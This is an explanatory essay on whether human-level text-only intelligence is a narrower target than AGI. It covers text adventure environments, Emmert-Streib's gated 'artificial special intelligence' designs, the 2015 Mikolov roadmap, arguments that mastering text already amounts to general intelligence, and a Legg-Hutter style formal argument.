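# Text-only intelligence as a narrower target than artificial general intelligence

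## What a text-only system is

Text-only intelligence is human-level ability on tasks that begin and end in text, such as drafting a contract, checking a proof or answering a letter from a worried patient. It is narrower than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. A text-only system might be far broader, able to handle any task done in writing, and still be unable to look at a photograph, listen to a cough or repair a leaking pipe.

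Whether AGI must handle the photograph and the pipe depends on the definition. Dozens of differing definitions of intelligence and AGI are in circulation, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that the word "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It deliberately leaves out motor skill and touch but tests seeing and hearing alongside reading and writing, so a text-only system would fail some of its tests.

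### The agent and its environment

Much of the argument about text-only systems concerns agents. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whereas a plain question-answering program only answers. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition of the term and notes that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI writes of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a language model that directs its own steps and use of tools. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adopts the older account, in which an agent perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts. An agent's environment is everything it receives information from and acts on. The loop of observing, acting and observing the result is called the perception-action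 cycle.

A text adventure game, in which the player reads a description of a place and types what to do there, is a minimal example of the cycle. The best known is *Zork*, whose opening is reproduced in *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018). The player is outdoors, near a white house with a boarded-up front door, and can see a small mailbox. The player types "open mailbox", and the game answers that there is a leaflet inside. The player types "take leaflet", and the game answers "Taken." These exchanges are two turns of the cycle, and the player can be a program or a person.

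Côté and colleagues also define the game formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under incomplete information. At turn $t$ the game is in a state $s_t$, which covers everything in the game's world, including the leaflet in the closed mailbox. The agent sees only an observation $o_t$, the few lines on the screen, which at the start mention a mailbox but no leaflet. The agent issues a command $c_t$, and the game moves to a new state with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, c_t)$. Some moves earn a reward $r_t$, usually points. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later points count for less than earlier ones.

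The gap between $s_t$ and $o_t$ causes much of the difficulty. The game may print "Taken." whether the player has picked up a blue key or a red apple, so the agent must remember what it picked up to know whether it has the key when it reaches a locked blue chest. It also has to find commands that work, since the player can type any text but the game recognises very little of it. These problems require memory, planning and common sense, even though the agent has no vision or body.

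### What a language model does

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. It computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *LLM Introduction* (2026), a set of course slides from Argonne National Laboratory, "The cat sat on the mat." becomes seven tokens, including the full stop, with the numbers 20, 51, 88, 12, 20, 74 and 9. "The" and "the" are both 20 here, though real tokenizers usually give the capitalised word its own number. The model then converts each number into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts until words with similar meanings have similar lists.

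The model uses the embeddings to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given all the tokens so far. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 200,000, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). The program draws one token from this probability distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different replies, as Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha point out in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026).

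A language model learns its probabilities by repeatedly guessing the next word in existing text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with "Mary had a little lamb". The model gets "Mary" and guesses the next word. The training program compares the guess with the real next word, "had", and uses backpropagation to adjust the numbers inside the model so that "had" becomes more likely. Then the model gets "Mary had" and guesses again. Training on an enormous quantity of text lets the model do much more than complete nursery rhymes. For example, if it can finish the sentence "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named", it has in effect answered a question. The model still needs further training before it reliably follows instructions.

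To make the model an agent, someone has to connect its output to an environment and feed the results back to it, which takes little work with a text game. *Playing With AI* (2026) describes tests of general-purpose chat models on *Zork*. The basic instruction said only that the model was playing *Zork*, that the user would supply the game's output, and that the model should reply with valid commands and nothing else. The model receives the room description as text and continues it with a command. The game's response is then added to the text from which the model predicts its next move.

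### Four meanings of "text-only"

"Text-only" can describe the data a system learned from, the input it takes, the output it produces, or the tasks it was tested on. Researchers call a kind of input or output, such as text, images or sound, a modality, and they call a model that handles several modalities multimodal. A system can be text-only in one respect and multimodal in another.

*A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (Jansen, 2021) describes agents that learn tasks in a written version of an environment, then move to a three-dimensional version of the same place, where they have to connect what they know to what they see. They complete tasks faster than agents that train on both versions together. These agents learned the tasks from text, but once finished they take in images. Strictly speaking, their training stops being text-only when they start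 learning to make that connection, so the label "text-only" can stop applying to a system as it develops.

An image generator takes only text as input, such as "a fox in the snow", but its output is a picture. Its training material also included pictures, because it had to learn from them what foxes look like.

Visual question answering is the reverse case. As Lassiter and Bent describe it, the system receives a fixed view of a scene and a question about it, then answers in words, so only its output is purely text. Text output can also do more than inform a reader. When a model has tools, text it writes can start another program, which may send a message or change a file. "Produces only text" therefore describes the form of a system's output and doesn't limit its effects.

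A text-only test can be given to a system that also handles other kinds of input. *Playing With AI* tested chat models on *Zork* purely through text, but many general-purpose chat models like these also accept pictures. A *Zork* score gives no information about abilities the test leaves out, such as interpreting pictures.

The boundary between text and images is also unclear. Côté and colleagues mention two old adventure games, *Infidel* and *Seastalker*, that print drawings and a sonar map made of typed characters. A program that treats the screen as a string of words loses part of what a person would see there, such as the map.

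It matters which of the four a writer means, because evidence about one does not carry over to the next. For example, text might be enough to examine a mind but not to form one. It might also be enough to form a mind that would still need a camera to be useful in a kitchen.

### From the typed conversation to text worlds

The restriction to text is older than any of these systems. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with something definite. He started from a parlour game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. The answers should be written or, better, typed, so that voices give nothing away, and ideally a teleprinter connects the rooms. Turing then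 asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

Turing chose the typed channel because it draws a "fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He thought typed questions still allowed a very wide test, since they could bring in almost any field of human endeavour. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The imagined witness pauses for about thirty seconds before answering the last with 105621, which is 100 too low, and Turing does not comment on the error.

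Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. His teleprinter is a restriction in the fourth sense above, because it limits how the machine is examined. The rules don't require the machine to have learned from text, or forbid it from using a camera outside the test.

Text worlds extend the restriction to the environment. They began as entertainment. *Zork* came out of MIT in 1977, and Infocom released it commercially in 1980. Decades later, researchers began using such games for experiments. *Zork* was too hard for the learning programs of 2018, so Côté and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, built TextWorld to generate games with as many rooms, objects and steps to the goal as an experiment required. Language appealed to them because an agent can learn that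 opening a door gives access to the next room without having to deal with the physics of turning a knob in three dimensions.

Text worlds were also attractive because they take less work to build. Jansen, in a survey drawing on 108 articles, notes that a new object needs only a description and some rules, not a 3D model. Text worlds also tend to offer more actions, with dozens of verbs and thousands of valid verb-object combinations, while a 3D simulator typically has movement and one or a few other commands. However, what an agent learns in a text world has limited transfer to real surroundings, at least by itself, so interest has grown in hybrid worlds that present the same place in both text and 3D.

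Language models have since become the usual players of these games, which now serve as tests. *TextQuests* (2025) collects 25 Infocom games and lets models play them with or without the official hint booklets. In *TALES* (2025), another suite of text adventures, the best agents of the time got 29.1% of the available points in *Zork*, even though the models had very probably seen transcripts of the game in training. However, the experimenters stopped every run at 100 steps to save money, and the game takes well over 100 to finish, so no agent could have finished it. Models have since improved. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an agent using that Anthropic model was the first to escape a ten-room dungeon built in April as a private benchmark. One person's small puzzle is weak evidence about models in general, but it has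 the advantage over *Zork* of not having been on the internet for decades.

Most of these researchers used text worlds as a simple place to study abilities that they wanted elsewhere. Some writers now propose that AI research should make text itself the goal and aim for a system that can do whatever people can do with text, leaving aside sight, sound and physical action, because that target is easier to reach than AGI and carries fewer risks. Others hold that the target is no narrower than AGI, since anything that had truly mastered text would already have general intelligence. A third group holds that text alone cannot produce human-level ability, because words get their meaning through grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to, which people acquire by perceiving and acting.

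## The proposal to aim for text-only intelligence

In *Is ChatGPT the way toward artificial general intelligence* (2024), Frank Emmert-Streib, a researcher at Tampere University in Finland, argues that ChatGPT cannot develop into AGI but that a modified version might reach a narrower goal, which he calls artificial special intelligence. He submitted the paper in July 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The paper is a perspective article, so he argues from definitions and diagrams and uses no data.

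### Three shortcomings of ChatGPT

Emmert-Streib takes AGI to mean an agent that can perform any intellectual task a person can. He lists five components that theories of AGI usually include: learning, reasoning, perception, knowledge representation, and the flexibility to carry skills from one area to another. Nearly every approach also needs the perception-action cycle. His example is AIXI, a mathematical theory that Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s. AIXI combines optimal prediction in an unknown world with optimal decision-making in a known one. Nobody can build it because it needs infinite computing power, but it describes an ideal agent that repeatedly acts and collects rewards.

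He then puts ChatGPT in the agent's place in the cycle and finds three shortcomings. ChatGPT cannot act on its environment, because its output goes to a user and changes nothing by itself. It has no policy function, the part of an agent that selects actions, usually written $\pi(a \mid h)$ for the probability of action $a$ after a history $h$ of observations and earlier actions. Its environment also consists only of text.

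The first two are related, since an agent needs a policy to select an action, and even then developers can stop it from carrying the action out. Engineers could fix both by modifying ChatGPT. Emmert-Streib regards the third as a property of the environment rather than a technical limitation, and leaves it unchanged.

The lack of a policy is a less clear-cut fault than he suggests. When an experimenter connects an ordinary chat model to *Zork*, its next-token probabilities serve as a policy over typed commands, without any new internal component. In 2023, ChatGPT mainly lacked the connection. It has since gained tools that provide one, as well as the ability to take in images.

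### The definition

If the third shortcoming is accepted, the environment becomes a text world without images or audio, where an agent needs no physical sensors, motors or body. Emmert-Streib defines artificial special intelligence as the ability to do "any intellectual task that a human being can, based on text data". He admits that "artificial text intelligence" would be more precise but prefers a name that mirrors AGI.

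This differs from his definition of AGI only in its last four words, which are ambiguous. They could mean that the tasks are given as text or that the agent learned from text. He also writes of contenting ourselves with tasks that involve only text, which favours the first reading. On that reading, a system trained on millions of photographs could still qualify if it did everything people can do with written tasks.

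The definition also puts no limit on subject or difficulty. It covers the contract, the proof and the letter from the worried patient, and it covers most office work once someone has typed up the facts. It may even cover the greatest scientific discoveries. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, propose giving a machine all the information available before 1905 and seeing whether it arrives at special relativity. They intend this as a sign that a machine might become superintelligent, meaning far better than people in every domain. But a human being did produce special relativity, and he worked largely from written physics and published the result in writing, so a literal reading of the definition takes it in. (Benrimoh and colleagues do not assume that text is enough. They would let the machine ask for the results of experiments and take in real or simulated sensory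 data.)

Emmert-Streib does not specify whether "a human being" means an average person, an expert or the best person who ever lived, and much depends on which is meant. The word "special" restricts the form of the tasks but not their difficulty.

### Three designs

The first design, GPT-in-the-loop, turns ChatGPT into a full agent through four modifications. Developers give the program access to the environment so that it can collect new text, a reward from the environment, a policy in its inner structure, and the ability to write its output into the text world. For example, a program that read a public forum, posted replies and treated readers' votes as its reward would have all four.

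In 2023, Emmert-Streib thought all of this was technically feasible, but the fourth modification worried him because it would let the program publish anything. The program could post false answers on social media, manipulate the people who read its posts, and even persuade them to commit crimes. Since its environment would still be only text, GPT-in-the-loop could at best reach artificial special intelligence.

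His second design, a large language model with private input (LLM-PI), avoids these dangers by removing the system's ability to act on its environment. This leaves the perception-action cycle open, so the system is no longer autonomous. It still reads public text, and users can also give it notes, files or confidential documents through a separate channel. A company could supply its internal manuals, for example, and the system would answer questions about them.

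He expected the private channel to be slow because the model would need another round of fine-tuning, which is further training on particular material, before it could use what the user supplies. He thought the wait might make real-time conversation impractical. Retraining is often unnecessary, because the program can add the document to the text from which the model predicts, as the *Zork* experimenters did with the game's responses. He also expected the system to adapt to its user over time, which creates a privacy risk if outsiders get hold of the data, but he thought suitable policies could manage that risk.

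LLM-PI can still produce false or manipulative text, but the user reads it first and decides whether to publish it or act on it.

The third design, gLLM-PI, automates that job. It keeps the private input and restores the system's actions, but places a gate between the system and the environment that lets some actions through and blocks others. Emmert-Streib thinks this design could reach artificial special intelligence.

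### The medical example

Emmert-Streib illustrates the gates with four versions of a system, each narrower than the last. The least restricted version must be polite, which he expects to produce formal conversation. The second must also be politically correct. The third must also make falsifiable statements, by which he means it must stay factual and clearly separate facts from hypotheses. The fourth must do all this and talk only about medicine.

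He gives the list in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Let $g_i(a) = 1$ if output $a$ satisfies restriction $i$, and $0$ if it does not. The version with the first $k$ restrictions may then produce the outputs in the set

$$A_k = \{a : g_1(a) = g_2(a) = \dots = g_k(a) = 1\},$$

and therefore $A_4 \subseteq A_3 \subseteq A_2 \subseteq A_1$. A rude remark about headaches fails at the first gate. A courteous and accurate remark about interest rates passes the first three and fails at the fourth. If the developers replace medicine with economics, as he suggests they could, the remark about interest rates gets through and advice about headaches does not.

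In a second example, he leaves out political correctness because its meaning differs between countries and changes over time. The remaining gates are manners, falsifiability and medicine. He proposes comparing this less restricted system with the first to see how the missing gate affects the conversation. The order of the gates changes which versions appear along the way, but it doesn't affect the final system, since an output has to pass all of them.

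These restrictions are of different kinds. Politeness concerns tone, political correctness concerns local norms, falsifiability concerns the standard a claim must meet, and medicine is a subject area. Only falsifiability has much to do with accuracy, and taken literally it is a weak requirement. A statement is falsifiable if some observation could prove it wrong, so even a false claim such as "Aspirin cures measles" qualifies.

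His own explanation of the gate adds a requirement that the system separate facts from hypotheses. To enforce this, the gate would have to identify which medical statements are facts, so it would need much of the expertise it is supposed to check. He does not explain how a gate would recognise any of the four properties.

The subject gate has a similar weakness. Emmert-Streib writes that the narrowest version resembles a medical expert, but blocking every other subject doesn't give the system any more medical knowledge than the underlying model has.

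The gated versions also conflict with the definition. He counts every one of them as a form of artificial special intelligence, but a system that may talk only about medicine does not perform every intellectual task that a person can do from text. They could still fit the definition if the model had the full range of ability and the gate allowed the use of only part of it. In that case, the gates would make the goal no easier to reach, because developers would have to build the whole ability before restricting it. Building only the medical part would be easier, but the result would be a specialist program.

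### Whether the target is easier to reach

Emmert-Streib makes two arguments for aiming at text-only intelligence, one about difficulty and one about harm. The argument about difficulty starts from robotics. Robot designers have to cope with mechanical constraints and limited sensors, and a body that suits one task may be useless for the next. They also rely on approximations, which depend on assumptions, to connect the physical world with the program's version of it. A text agent avoids these problems because its world already consists of text. He adds that this world is realistic, since it contains the texts that people exchange at every level of society.

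A text-only system requires less engineering than AGI, but how much less depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI must include a robot that can do housework, the difference is enormous. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues already leaves out motor skill and touch, so under that definition a text-only system mainly avoids the need for sight and hearing.

Sight and hearing do not always require a body, since a program can process a photograph or a recording as a file. The embodiment argument therefore supports limiting the goal to digital tasks, which would include describing photographs and transcribing interviews. Emmert-Streib goes further and excludes images and sound altogether because ChatGPT, as he describes it, reads and writes only text. This explains why he started with text better than it justifies limiting the goal to text.

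His own list of components gives another reason to doubt that text-only intelligence is much more attainable than AGI. A text world removes most of what he puts under perception, such as computer vision and touch, but leaves learning, reasoning, knowledge and flexibility unchanged. The text-only target is therefore much nearer only if the hard part of building AGI is perception and movement rather than reasoning and learning. His motive is sensible, but he offers no experiment, forecast or comparison of progress to show which is harder, so his claim remains a conjecture.

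### Whether the limit or the gates reduce harm

For the argument about harm, Emmert-Streib proposes sorting actions by their consequences. Uploading a report to a public repository may spread misinformation, while making an online purchase will certainly require another party to respond. Developers could allow some categories and forbid others. He also wants every text the system generates to carry a declaration of its origin, with a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, to prevent tampering.

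Almost all of the safety in his proposal comes from the gates, which do not depend on the limit to text. A company could also put them on a robot, or on an assistant that reads X-rays. The dangers he describes for GPT-in-the-loop, from misinformation to incitement to crime, all arise from text alone, and he counts even the online purchase as a text action. The limit to text does rule out harm that a machine could do with its own arms and wheels, but he does not discuss such harm.

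Limiting a system to text might still make the gates easier to build, because a person or another program can read and record everything the system does if it all passes through one text channel. This is harder with the movements of a robot arm. This seems a better safety argument for text than the ones he gives, although the gate must still be able to evaluate the text.

He also describes the text world differently in his two arguments. In the first, the agent needs no body because the text world is virtual and contains no physical entities. In the second, people outside that world read the text, believe it and spend money because of it. Both descriptions are accurate, but an agent that can work without a body can still cause harm outside the text world.

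Sorting actions looks like the most practical of the measures he suggests. A rule against purchases is fairly easy to check because a purchase has to go through a payment system. The gates in the medical example address the dangers he names less well. Suppose the system sends a patient a list of a drug's side effects but leaves out the benefits, and the patient stops taking the drug. The message could still pass all four gates by being polite, inoffensive, factual and medical. The declaration of origin would tell the patient that a machine wrote the message, which may help. But anyone can copy the words without the declaration, and a blockchain protects only the original record.

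The paper has attracted little discussion. Emmert-Streib's university listed 12 citations for it in July 2026. Benrimoh and colleagues cite it once, to support their remark that it "remains a controversial claim" that AI will soon match human intelligence in most or all domains. They do not discuss text-only systems as a target. No one appears to have published a reply to the proposal.

### The roadmap of 2015

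The idea of training an AI in a world of language is older than ChatGPT. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), at Facebook AI Research, set out a detailed plan for doing this in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*. Emmert-Streib does not cite the paper, though the world it describes closely resembles his text world.

The plan has three parts. The Learner is the machine in training. The Teacher is a simple script that sets tasks and gives rewards of 1 or −1. The Environment is another script, similar to a text adventure, with a grid of cells that contain walls, water, apples and pears. The Learner receives everything, including the rewards, as a single stream of bits and replies through a second stream.

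The lessons start with repeating single characters and then words. Next, the Learner has to send the command "I move" to the Environment. It produces random characters until it happens to send the right command to the right recipient and gets a reward. Later the command must also have the intended effect, so a Learner that faces a wall has to turn away before it can move and collect the reward. The Teacher then names sequences of actions. It has the Learner move and look until an apple appears, then tells it that this is called "find an apple". After one example, the phrase might just mean moving and looking twice, so the Teacher repeats the lesson with apples at different distances. After that, the Learner discovers that asking the Teacher for directions is faster than searching at random.

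Mikolov and colleagues wanted to score a Learner by how many new tasks it completes in a fixed time. The test tasks would differ considerably from the practice ones, so that a machine that merely memorises would not score well. For instance, the Teacher might speak a new language, or the Learner might have to buy and sell things without having encountered the rules of commerce.

Their reasons for choosing text overlap with Emmert-Streib's. Video would require a lot of infrastructure, slow the training of even simple models, and make it harder to design related tasks with a clear criterion of success. Language also gives a machine access to most of the knowledge people have written down.

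Their aim was different, though, because they meant the machine to leave the text world, which they call a "kindergarten". Once it had learned how to learn, they would connect it to people and the Internet. If language proved too narrow, the machine could receive images as streams of bits through the same channel. They warned that researchers who stayed in a simulation might overestimate the importance of its arbitrary features, and they thought it might be important to bring in reality "relatively soon". The finished machine should do roughly what a person can do with a computer, an Internet connection and the ability to communicate. *CommAI* (2017), a short follow-up that summarises and refines the plan, includes "a useful general AI" in its subtitle. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), a paper on routes to human-level AI, also presents the roadmap as a path to a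 general form of AI, with real-world interaction after the training.

Mikolov and colleagues knew that simulated worlds had a poor record. In Terry Winograd's Blocks World of 1971, a program communicated in natural language inside a small artificial world, but programmers had written its knowledge by hand and would have had to do the same for everything else in the real world. Mikolov's group hoped to avoid this by teaching the Learner to learn, much as schoolchildren practise arithmetic on artificial problems and then use it in shops. Turing had suggested a similar "child machine" in 1950, which a teacher would educate through rewards and language. He expected people to program much of it in advance, which he estimated would take sixty programmers fifty years, whereas the roadmap's Learner was to start with almost nothing.

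In the roadmap, the machine first learns from rewards in a small world and then learns word meanings from large amounts of text. Language models, which came later, learn from enormous amounts of text first, and developers then train them to follow instructions. The success of this approach weakens the roadmap's case for starting in a small world, but it doesn't settle whether text-only intelligence should be a stage or the final goal.

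The two proposals differ most on safety. Mikolov and colleagues accept that people might use intelligent machines for dubious purposes, but they call discussion of an AI's "friendliness" premature because they expected machines to need years, if not decades, to compete with humans. Their own example shows how much a machine could do with only text output. It assists Alice, an elderly woman who lives alone, and her son tells it that the doctor wants her to move for at least an hour a day. The machine finds her a 15-minute yoga video. Later, when she says she is going out for groceries, it looks up the distances and suggests walking to a market, a round trip of about 45 minutes. The roadmap presents this as intended behavior and includes no check on the machine's messages before they reach Alice.

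## The view that mastering text already is general intelligence

Some writers think that a machine able to do everything people do with text would already be AGI. If they are right, text-only intelligence is the same target as AGI, and aiming for it would not reduce the work or the risk.

The pseudonymous blogger Philosophy Bear made this case on LessWrong in late 2022, in *Language models are nearly AGIs but we don’t notice it*. He imagined a model called Great Palm, which would combine the fluency of OpenAI's GPT-3 with the question-answering ability of Google's PaLM-540B, and compared it with a person who can only read a screen and type on a keyboard. He argued that Great Palm could make a reasonable attempt at almost every task open to that person, and that it would be hard to find one where the average human did better. He thinks a system with that range is very close to AGI.

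The obvious objection is that Great Palm couldn't draw, listen to music or tell an apple from a banana. Philosophy Bear replies that Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, couldn't listen to music either, and nobody doubts that she had general intelligence. He also thinks the content of a problem matters more than its modality. For example, a model might analyse music if someone converted the notation into text.

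He does not claim that text is the only way to show intelligence, since most people who ever lived could not read. He also doesn't require success at every task. He writes that if we met aliens, each species would probably fail at some things the other can do, but both would still be general intelligences. He accepts that someone could define general intelligence so that Keller counts and Great Palm doesn't, and that the dispute is then about definitions.

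Philosophy Bear's standard is also lower than Emmert-Streib's. A "reasonable go" at most written tasks is much less than the ability to do any intellectual task a person can do from text. (*Verbal parity*, a related essay on the same forum, sets the standard at doing better than 95% of English speakers.) A model could therefore be AGI by his standard and still fall well short of text-only intelligence.

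### Generality without perfection

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reach a similar conclusion about the chatbots of the time, which they compare to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. Earlier AI systems had one job each. MYCIN, from the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections, and IBM's Deep Blue only played chess. Language models, they argue, are competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as the task can be posed and answered in ordinary language and the result can be measured. The writer Robin Sloan drew the same contrast between single-purpose systems and language models in a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

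Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasize in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from the instructions it receives. They invent the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters and suggest asking a model for examples. A model that can follow such a request is no longer restricted to the tasks in its training data, because it can attempt anything a user can describe.

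This is a good reason to think that language has an unusually wide reach. However, some tasks that can be described in text cannot be carried out in text, such as riding a bicycle to the station. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also count handling images, sound and robotic sensors among their five kinds of generality, so their case for AGI does not rest on text alone.

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made the claim again in a comment in *Nature* in 2026. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. They do not require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman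 ability, because no individual would meet all of those conditions.

The four researchers sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test examines. The second includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people make. They think the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is enough for general intelligence because we don't require the third of people.

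Johnson also mentions a March 2025 study in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for human 73% of the time, far more often than they did the actual humans. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges were probably responding to the program's style, which is a poor guide to how much it can do.

Chen and his co-authors respond to the objection that language models have no body by citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Hawking shows that a person can lose nearly all movement and remain a great physicist. But he could see and hear, and he had grown up with an able body, so his case fits only one of the four meanings of "text-only", the one about output.

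In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replied that success on benchmarks is not by itself general intelligence, because a benchmark tests specific abilities under controlled conditions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had conceded part of this in 2023. When a person passes a law exam, we assume they can also do many related things the exam didn't test. A model trained for that exam may not be able to do them, and the models that passed such exams were not qualified lawyers. The objection applies to any test, with or without pictures. It casts doubt on whether current models have mastered text, but leaves open whether mastering text would be general intelligence.

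### Memory and agency

Philosophy Bear thought that Great Palm lacked one thing, continual learning, which he calls "continuous learning". A language model can use the text in its context window as short-term memory, but its long-term memory stops growing when training ends. He wanted a model that keeps the important parts of everything it reads. He recognised that this is very hard to achieve, but guessed that it would take much less time than reaching GPT-3 and PaLM had.

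One commenter on the essay doubted that AGI needs continual learning, since a person with amnesia is presumably still generally intelligent. That seems right about intelligence in the ordinary sense, but the text-only target includes tasks that depend on memory. For example, a lawyer who works on a case for six months, entirely through documents, has to remember in June what she worked out in January, and a system that cannot do the same has not mastered text.

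Another commenter thought the biggest missing piece was agency, because a text predictor answers prompts and does not decide what to write about next. Philosophy Bear's essay does not discuss this. Someone replied that a model in constant contact with people would be acting all the time, which would not be importantly different from acting unprompted. The counterargument was that the physical world also responds constantly to what people do, and nobody calls the Earth an intelligence. The discussion ended with the suggestion that a model, unlike the Earth, could understand new concepts and use them to solve problems.

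Johnson reports that Chen and his co-authors think autonomy adds nothing to a system's intelligence, though it makes responsible design more urgent. In any case, an agent can pursue goals through text alone, as programs that play *Zork* do. A text-only system could therefore have or lack either memory or agency, so neither objection is a reason to add pictures or a body.

### Language as the whole problem of AI

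The claim that language contains the rest of intelligence is much older than these models. AI researchers used to call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require solving all of AI. A 1993 entry for *AI-complete* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, gives the examples of building a system that sees as well as a human and building one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. According to the entry, every attempt by then had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" these problems seemed to need, even though each looks like a separate module.

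In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Shapiro argues that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. His reasons are that people have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into language, and that understanding language requires encyclopedic knowledge.

The second step is easy to see in a sentence such as "The lorry could not go under the bridge because it was too low." Here "it" means the bridge, but if the last word were "tall", "it" would mean the lorry. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader has to know something about lorries and bridges to tell which is meant. Other sentences depend on knowledge of medicine, marriage or tax law, and a system that understood all of them would know a great deal about the world.

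This supports the claim that a text-only system would be about as hard to build as AGI, which counts against Emmert-Streib's hope of an easier target. It gives less support to the claim that the finished system could do everything else. The term "AI-complete" is modelled on "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all the others, because they know how to translate one problem into another efficiently. Nobody has given such a translation from language to vision or robotics. Shapiro lists vision and robotics as AI-complete too, along with learning and reasoning, but for vision he has to read "interpreting" an image "broadly enough" that it requires general intelligence.

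He also points out that nobody has well-defined criteria for judging whether a person understands a language, so there cannot be any for a program. This makes a "complete" language system hard to recognise.

Text compression is one way to measure understanding. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, because it needs to store only what it failed to predict. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) survey intelligence tests and report that the best compressors needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people could manage with about 1 because they also use their knowledge of the world and of how arguments go. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well would know which replies a human is likely to give, so it could pass a Turing test. But Legg and Hutter doubt that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI, and they note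 that little of what a young child knows about dealing with the world would help to compress an encyclopedia.

### The formal argument

Legg and Hutter also supply the mathematics for a more exact version of the claim. They start from an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, as in a text game, the environment sends a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. For an agent $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$, the value $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total, so the sum stays finite without the discount factor $\gamma$. The agent's universal intelligence is then

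$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$ on a chosen reference computer. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly in almost all the others.

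The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the data. Someone taking an intelligence test might be asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that favor the simple pattern.

Their definitions treat percepts and actions as symbols from finite lists, without singling out text. In their examples, an agent might have the actions left, right, up and down, and might perceive cold, warm or hot. A program can number the symbols on any such list and print the numbers, so a percept from any sense can become text in the form of a string of digits.

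Take any environment $\mu$ and attach a translator that prints each percept as text and converts typed commands back into actions. If the agent types something unintelligible, the translator substitutes a default action. The result is a text environment $\mu'$ with the same rewards. If the translator is $c$ bits long, then

$$K(\mu') \le K(\mu) + c .$$

Now suppose an agent has mastered text environments, and let $s(\mu')$ be the amount by which its expected reward in $\mu'$ falls short of the best possible. With a translator of its own, the agent can play the original environment $\mu$ with exactly the same shortfall. Adding up over all environments gives

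$$\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, s(\mu') \;\le\; 2^{c} \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu')}\, s(\mu') .$$

The left side is the agent's weighted shortfall across all environments, while the sum on the right covers only text environments. An agent with no shortfall in text therefore has no shortfall anywhere, so by this measure perfect mastery of text is perfect general intelligence.

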